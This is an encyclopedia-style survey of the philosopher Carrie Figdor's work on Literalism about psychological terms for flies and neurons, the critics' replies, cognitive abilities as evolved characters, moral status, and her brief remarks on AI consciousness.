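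This works better for "decide" than for "prefer". The drift-diffusion model describes a process inside the fly, which a purely behavioral reading leaves out. But a reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested that a neuron's "preference" is only its tuning: it fires more for some stimuli than for others. He thought neuroscientists would show a graph and drop the word if anyone took it psychologically. If he is right, the scientists' intentions count against Literalism in one of its main examples.

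### Objections and replies

Schwitzgebel's fellow commentators in the 2020 symposium, which appeared in *Mind & Language*, were Edouard Machery and Zoe Drayson.

Machery developed the idea about technical senses in *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020). He argued that most of these uses extend senses that the words already had, and that those senses may be behaviorist. Gardeners who say that ash trees prefer moist soil, for example, mean only that the trees grow better there. In *Why literalism is still the best game in town* (2020), Figdor denied that Machery had found a better interpretation and concluded that the exchange had strengthened Literalism.

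Figdor's earlier demand for a reason to treat humans differently is weaker against Machery, because psychological words already have a behaviorist sense that people can use for humans too. His objection remains strong for words like "prefer" and "want", but is weaker where researchers use a psychological word for a step in a process, such as collecting evidence.

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, attacked the argument from models. Engineers use equations for the flow of liquids to predict traffic without concluding that traffic is liquid, so Drayson argued that a decision model that fits flies does not show that they decide. Drayson also pointed to other models of human decision-making, which describe people setting goals, recalling options and choosing a strategy, or describe activity in particular brain areas. These models do not fit flies, which Drayson counted as evidence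 that flies do not decide.

Figdor replied that Literalism survives these objections as well. Part of an answer is in her blog posts, where she calls a model's fit strong but provisional evidence and says it shows at least a similarity of structure. She could also say that some of the models Drayson cites describe how humans decide, not what deciding is. A model of human vision would not fit mantis shrimp either, though mantis shrimp also see.

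The traffic example is still a serious problem. One of Figdor's own examples supports it, because economists have applied the Lotka-Volterra equations to wages and jobs by changing the construal, so that the equations no longer describe predators and prey. Figdor can point out that the fly researchers kept the psychological construal, but this shows only what they meant, and they could have been wrong. Her claim about meaning can survive the objection, but the claim that flies really decide needs more evidence than the model provides.

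Drayson also doubted that psychological concepts are changing. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, have long allowed that octopuses or Martians could have them, so the old concepts were never only about humans. In her reply, Figdor again defends Literalism as a whole. Her *Synthese* paper suggests a more specific answer, that philosophers who grant that other animals have mental states still tend to judge them by accounts of belief modeled on people. This is a fair point about many theories, but it may show only that philosophers applied the old concepts too narrowly, and Literalism does not require the concepts to have changed.

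Schwitzgebel mostly supported the book, and Figdor welcomed his commentary as such. *Against the Mind-Package View of Minds* (2019), an early version of his symposium paper, criticized the assumption that anything with one mental ability must have the rest, including feelings, plans and a sense of its own body. He noted that a fetus develops gradually, and that it is hard to believe it gains all of these at once. His argument helps Figdor answer people who think that a neuron with preferences would need feelings. But if mental abilities come separately, each psychological verb needs its own evidence, and showing that flies decide does little to show that neurons have preferences.

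Ángel García Rodríguez raised a different objection in *Cognition beyond the human domain* (2020), a review in *Philosophical Psychology*. He argued that Figdor assumes what she needs to prove. The fly researchers took it for granted that flies make decisions and asked whether a mutation affected the process. According to García Rodríguez's *Reply to Figdor* (2020), she answered that her argument rests mainly on scientific practice, and that scientists who extend a model are entitled to make such assumptions. He agreed that scientists may make them, but denied that a philosopher may do so when asking whether flies can literally decide.

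He is right if the question is whether flies decide. But Literalism is a claim about what scientists mean, and their assumption is evidence of that. People who assume that flies make decisions, and then study how, are probably not speaking metaphorically. The objection therefore leaves much of Literalism intact, though it weakens the case for thinking that minds are as widespread as the scientific reports suggest.

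García Rodríguez also thought Figdor had overlooked the possibility that mental abilities have no essence, unlike gold, whose essence is its atomic structure. Instances of an ability could share overlapping features without any single feature being common to all, with humans as typical examples and flies as unusual ones. Figdor replied that she rejects essences too, so his view is compatible with hers, but she suspected that it made nonhuman abilities into lesser versions of human ones. He answered that a cucumber is an untypical fruit but not a lesser one.

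This brings the two of them close together, but it somewhat weakens the comparison with gold. Atomic structure settles whether two samples are the same metal, but there is nothing similar for deciding, so Figdor needs another way to say when two processes are similar enough to share the name.

### What the argument covers

Figdor defended Literalism for living things and their parts, not for machines. A reader of her post on the evidence brought up memristors, electronic components that can imitate an amoeba's responses to cold. She replied that she had not argued that such devices have mental states and would consider nonliving cases in later work. She wrote that the restriction to biology is "empirical, not conceptual or logical" and may be temporary, given advances in artificial intelligence.

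Her argument from models would need changes before it could apply to software. It relies on the fact that researchers don't control whether a model fits a fly or a neuron. But programmers can write the temporal-difference rule directly into a program. The program then fits the rule by design, so the fit is not a discovery about what the program can do.

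## Mental abilities as evolved traits, and the question of artificial minds

After a 2019 research visit to the University of Sydney, Figdor began arguing that psychologists should identify mental abilities shared by very different animals the way biologists identify shared limbs and teeth. This proposal addresses a gap in *Pieces of Mind*, which had no clear test for when a fly's ability and a person's are similar enough to share a name.

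### Characters and phenotypes

A human arm, a bat's wing and a dolphin's flipper look different and do different work, but biologists count them all as forelimbs. In *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, Figdor (2023) uses the forelimb to distinguish characters from phenotypes. A character is a trait that biologists define across species, such as the forelimb of four-limbed vertebrates. A phenotype is one species' version of that character, such as the human arm. Biologists define the forelimb by a few similarities, such as its position in the body and how it develops, and ignore most of the differences between arms and wings.

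Two species may share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor, or because it evolved separately in each. Communication by sound, for example, seems to have evolved separately in birds, mammals and amphibians.

Appearance is a poor guide to whether two traits are the same character. Figdor (2024) points out in *Individuating Cognitive Characters* that a narwhal's tusk is a canine tooth. Nobody calls it a lesser tooth because it differs from ours, and nobody treats the cat's skull as the standard for skulls. But psychologists still describe animals' mental abilities as less than "full-fledged" when they differ from human ones. In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, Figdor (2022) considers this habit incompatible with evolutionary theory.

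The distinction also clarifies claims that an ability is uniquely human. Every phenotype is unique to its species, so it is trivial that only humans have human reasoning. To show that only humans reason at all, researchers would need evidence about other species. For comparison, people once thought menopause was unique to humans, but killer whales and pilot whales have it too. Biologists could discover this because their definition of menopause did not require a human lifespan.

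Language is a harder case. Some linguists define syntax by an operation, Merge, that combines units into larger ones. Balari and Lorenzo suggested that some birds may have the same operation but less working memory, which would explain why their songs have a simpler structure than our sentences. On this hypothesis, language could exist without the nested clauses found in human language. Figdor wants a definition of language that makes it possible to find out whether birds have it, though she does not claim that they do.

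### Episodic memory in people and jays

The psychologist Endel Tulving defined episodic memory in 1972 as memory of one's own past experiences. At first the evidence came mostly from what people said about their memories. Then experiments showed that scrub jays can recall what food they hid and where and when they hid it. Tulving replied in 2005 that true episodic memory requires autonoetic consciousness, the awareness of reliving an event from one's own past, and that only humans have it.

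Some researchers responded by dropping this requirement. Jays can then count as having episodic memory, but it becomes harder to distinguish episodic memory from knowledge of facts. A jay might know that there is a worm under a stone without remembering burying it.

Clayton and Russell kept the requirement but reinterpreted it, proposing that the essential part of reliving an event is the spatial viewpoint from which the animal experienced it. A jay would remember from a jay's viewpoint, as a person does from a human one. Figdor favors this approach because it makes episodic memory a character, which a species can have in its own way or lack. She calls the proposal speculative, since scientists have no widely accepted criteria for consciousness in other species.

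Tulving's defenders can object that a viewpoint is not enough, because you can picture a room as seen from its doorway without any sense of having stood there. If that sense is what makes a memory episodic, Clayton and Russell have dropped the requirement too. Figdor's distinction helps show that the two sides disagree over whether the sense belongs to episodic memory in general or only to the human version, though it does not settle who is right.

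In 2024 Figdor described how researchers settled a similar question about stereopsis, the ability to see depth by combining the slightly different views from two eyes. Charles Wheatstone demonstrated it in humans in 1838, and scientists long thought no other species had it. Later experiments found it in macaques and, in 1983, in praying mantises. Mantis stereopsis relies on movement and changes in brightness, so a mantis can judge the distance to moving prey but may miss a motionless, camouflaged insect.

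Nityananda and Read responded in 2017 with a revised definition that required two lines of sight instead of two eyes, and information about three-dimensional structure instead of depth specifically. Some psychologists objected that true stereopsis includes an experience of depth. Figdor answers that this experience may be part of human stereopsis without being part of stereopsis as such.

Figdor sees a repeating process in which researchers define an ability from a few species, test another species, provisionally accept that it has the ability, and revise the definition as they learn how that species does it. Mantis researchers had accepted the 1983 result for decades before anyone proposed the new definition. With memory in jays, even the provisional acceptance is in dispute. Figdor admits that in research on cognition "every nonhuman species raises eyebrows". A skeptic who doesn't accept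 that jays have the ability has no reason to revise its definition.

### The missing map of cognition

Biologists have placed many bodily characters on the tree of life, but few cognitive ones. Figdor raised this problem in *How to build a phylogenetic bridge to charismatic cognition* (2025), a commentary on Sheryl Coombs and Michael Trestman. They had argued that vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods such as octopuses evolved complex brains independently, and thought that a few traits, including high-resolution eyes, flexible limbs and fast movement, had made this possible. Figdor objected that it was unclear "how we are supposed to get from here to there", from such bodies to advanced cognition. She wanted a hierarchy of cognitive characters, with specific abilities nested inside broader ones and each linked to a branch of the tree.

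Coombs and Trestman (2025), in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, agreed that this would be ideal but said that cognitive traits are hard to define in ways that researchers can test across many kinds of animals. They had relied partly on directly observable behavior, such as building structures or carrying food back to a home base. Nobody has tested many of the relevant species, so a trait may seem absent from a species only because no one has looked for it.

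This problem affects Figdor's own program at least as much. An anatomist can examine a limb before deciding how to classify it, but a psychologist has to infer memory from behavior, which requires some definition of memory. Figdor had conceded in 2022 that research on cognitive characters "remains largely a task for the future".

### Moral status

Figdor also used research on animal minds to criticize a common view in ethics. In "The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism" (2020), she uses "humanists" to mean people who give every human a higher moral status than any other animal, directly or indirectly because of humans' superior cognitive abilities. Some humanists also claim that their view is the strongest position from which to oppose racism and sexism. Figdor argues in her abstract on PhilPeople that discoveries of advanced cognition in other species, along with changes in how scientists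 compare species, reveal a prejudice in humanism. She thinks humanists' reasoning resembles common justifications for discrimination among humans.

The comparison has some historical support. In the *scala naturae*, or great chain of being, people ranked living things by their supposed perfection and put humans above all other animals. Figdor notes that this ranking also included racist distinctions that placed some groups of humans above others in intelligence.

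A humanist could answer that moral status depends on the details biologists leave out when they define a character. Perhaps chimpanzees reason, but only humans reason in a way that lets them make promises and answer for what they do. A narwhal's tusk is a canine tooth whatever its size, but its size affects how much harm it can do. Similarly, a difference that is irrelevant to classification might still matter morally.

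The objection shows that biology cannot settle the moral question by itself. But it also creates a problem for humanists, who want to include all humans, because infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot make promises. To include them, a humanist may have to appeal to species membership, and then needs to explain why species matters when race and sex do not.

In a 2022 article, Figdor argued for phasing out animal models of human mental disorders such as depression and schizophrenia. Her argument does not depend on animals and humans having equal moral status. Leading theories explain human minds partly by social and cultural factors, and researchers have not established how these relate to the minds and societies of other animals. The experiments may therefore benefit humans less than their defenders assume, while the animals still suffer.

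Figdor's *Relationship between cognition and moral status needs overhaul* (2020) is a commentary on a proposal to extend animal ethics to invertebrates. She welcomes the extension but says that drawing the line for moral concern there needs more defense.

### Three meanings of "cognition"

Whether a plant or a machine has cognitive abilities depends partly on what "cognition" means. In 2023 Figdor distinguished three conceptual schemes. In human cognition, people define each ability by its human version. In cybernetic cognition, they define abilities by information processing in feedback control systems, which use the results of their behavior to adjust it toward a goal. This approach grew out of the work of Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and other founders of computing and cybernetics. In phylogenetic cognition, abilities are evolved traits, and each species with a given ability has its own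 form of it.

| Scheme | Person | Scrub jay | Plant | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cognition | Sets the standard | Has at best something like episodic memory | Has no cognitive abilities, being too unlike a person | Has at best a lesser, "proto-" ability |
| Cybernetic cognition | Has memory | Has memory in the same sense | Has cognitive abilities, because it uses feedback to change its behavior | Has cognitive abilities if it processes information to control its behavior |
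| Phylogenetic cognition | Has the human form of episodic memory | May have its own form of episodic memory | Remains an open question | Falls outside a scheme for evolved organisms |

The cybernetic scheme covers the most cases but makes fewer distinctions. Baluška and Levin, for example, define memory roughly as a change in internal structure, caused by experience, that alters later responses. A person, a jay and a robot can all have memory in this sense. But the definition does not distinguish remembering yesterday's lunch from having acquired a reflex, and the scheme has no concept of episodic memory.

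Research on plants shows how phylogenetic questions could become more precise. Plants have specialized cells that send electrical signals over long distances. Miguel-Tomé and Llinás proposed in 2021 that such a network can be a nervous system even if it has no neurons. Biologists who accept this can ask what neurons and synapses add, and whether an organism needs them to learn associations, for example. Experiments testing whether plants can learn associations have been inconclusive. Having a nervous system would not in itself show that plants have minds.

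Figdor thinks that many disputes about who or what has cognition are verbal, because the two sides use different schemes. She considers all three schemes legitimate. The human scheme fits easily inside the phylogenetic one, since human mental abilities are phenotypes just as human arms are.

The schemes also differ in how far one can generalize from a known case. In the cybernetic scheme, if the same model fits the behavior of a person and a fly, one can attribute the ability to both with equal confidence. This resembles Figdor's argument from shared models in *Pieces of Mind*. In the phylogenetic scheme, confidence also depends on how closely the species are related, so the same evidence would usually give more reason to attribute a human ability to a monkey than to a fly.

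### Does the material matter?

The cybernetic and phylogenetic schemes conflict mainly over medium-independence, the claim that whether a system has a mental ability does not depend on what it is made of. Functionalists have traditionally accepted this claim. On their view, a computer running a sufficiently accurate model of a jay's brain would really remember, but if they are wrong, it might not remember anything.

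Figdor argued in 2022 that functionalists who take evolution seriously have to give up medium-independence. They define mental abilities partly by behavior, such as wincing in the case of pain. But behavior evolved together with the bodies that perform it, so she thinks the functions cannot be wholly separate from the structures that carry them out. Her view still allows some multiple realization, which she had defended in 2010. The revised definition of stereopsis, for instance, requires two lines of sight but not two eyes.

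Her argument also counts against basal cognition, the view that all living things have cognitive abilities. Some of its defenders define decision-making as combining information from several sources and acting on it. Figdor points out that bacteria and people would then have to share a kind of behavior that stayed the same through the evolution of complex cells and many-celled bodies. She finds this implausible but does not rule it out.

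A defender of machine minds could accept that mental abilities evolved with bodies and still hold that they are medium-independent. Flight in birds evolved along with feathers, but airplanes fly without them. Figdor can reply that a bird's wing and an airplane's wing are not the same biological character. She would still have to show that remembering is more like having a forelimb than like flying.

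In 2023 Figdor was more cautious, writing that nobody yet knows which biological details matter to cognition. She cited the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who argues that computational models of the brain omit features of neurons that do matter. If Chirimuuta is right, scientists may learn little about biological minds from such models. Figdor also left open how phylogenetic and cybernetic cognition are related. The first might turn out to be a special case of the second with added restrictions, or the two might not fit together in this way and scientists might keep both.

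### What Figdor says about AI

Figdor left machines out of her case for Literalism, saying she would consider them later, and she has published little about them since. Her most direct treatment is *The 21st Century Mind-Body Problem* (2026), published in *Philosophy of Science* in August. In the abstract, she says that research on animals and other organisms is changing the mind/body problem. Philosophers used to ask how the human mind relates to the human body, but now they also need to organize many types of minds into a hierarchy that reflects phylogeny. In a lecture, *The 21st Century Mind/Body Problem* (2025), she said that researchers should classify mental abilities and map them to phylogeny before trying to match them to types of brains.

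The paper also discusses how this change affects "modal claims about possible artificial (AI) consciousness", meaning claims about what is possible or necessary. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked about one such claim, that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. Participants tentatively supported it, partly because they saw no obvious barriers, though one consideration against it was that experience might require biological material. Figdor's abstract does not include her argument or conclusion about such claims, so it is unclear from the abstract whether she thinks AI consciousness is possible.

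Her 2026 review of *The Edge of Sentience*, by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, is closer to policy. The book is about how to treat humans, other animals and AI systems when their sentience is uncertain. According to Figdor's abstract, Birch starts from the widely shared belief that causing gratuitous suffering is wrong, and argues from it for protecting beings even when scientists disagree about their sentience. She calls the book "a manifesto for a nonpartisan think tank" and credits Birch with trying to widen the range of welfare policies that people in power will take seriously. These remarks do not commit her to any view about AI sentience.

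This review is the only publication since 2020 on her PhilPeople page with a title about AI safety or governance. Her New Books Network page lists two podcast episodes about AI. One description opens with fears that AI threatens humanity's existence, and the other with early systems into which programmers entered expert knowledge by hand. These descriptions introduce the guests' books, so they are not evidence of what Figdor thinks.

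### The second book and the study of animal names

Figdor is writing a second book, tentatively titled *Species-Neutral Psychology*, about how to define cognitive abilities from the perspective of biology. Her University of Iowa page also lists work in progress on psychology and moral status.

She has also directed a related empirical project on whether bonobos and dolphins use proper names. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Proper Names and Individual Uniqueness in Bonobos and Dolphins* lists a budget of $234,000 and dates of December 15, 2022 to December 14, 2025. Researchers already know that animals can learn labels, as dogs do for toys, but a proper name stays with one individual through changes of place, appearance and social role. Figdor's team also wanted to know whether animals use names to refer to a third party.

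The project had four investigators. Figdor supplied the theoretical framework for designing the experiments and interpreting the results. The dolphin researchers planned to compare how names and contact calls are used socially. The primatologist planned to test whether bonobos can identify individuals in photographs, and how they respond when a pictured face gradually changes.

The foundation describes the project's aims but no findings. *Do great apes know each other's names?* (Lewis, Kano and colleagues, 2026) examines whether chimpanzees and bonobos recognize the names that human caretakers give their groupmates. Figdor is not an author, and the University of St Andrews record of the study does not link it to her project.
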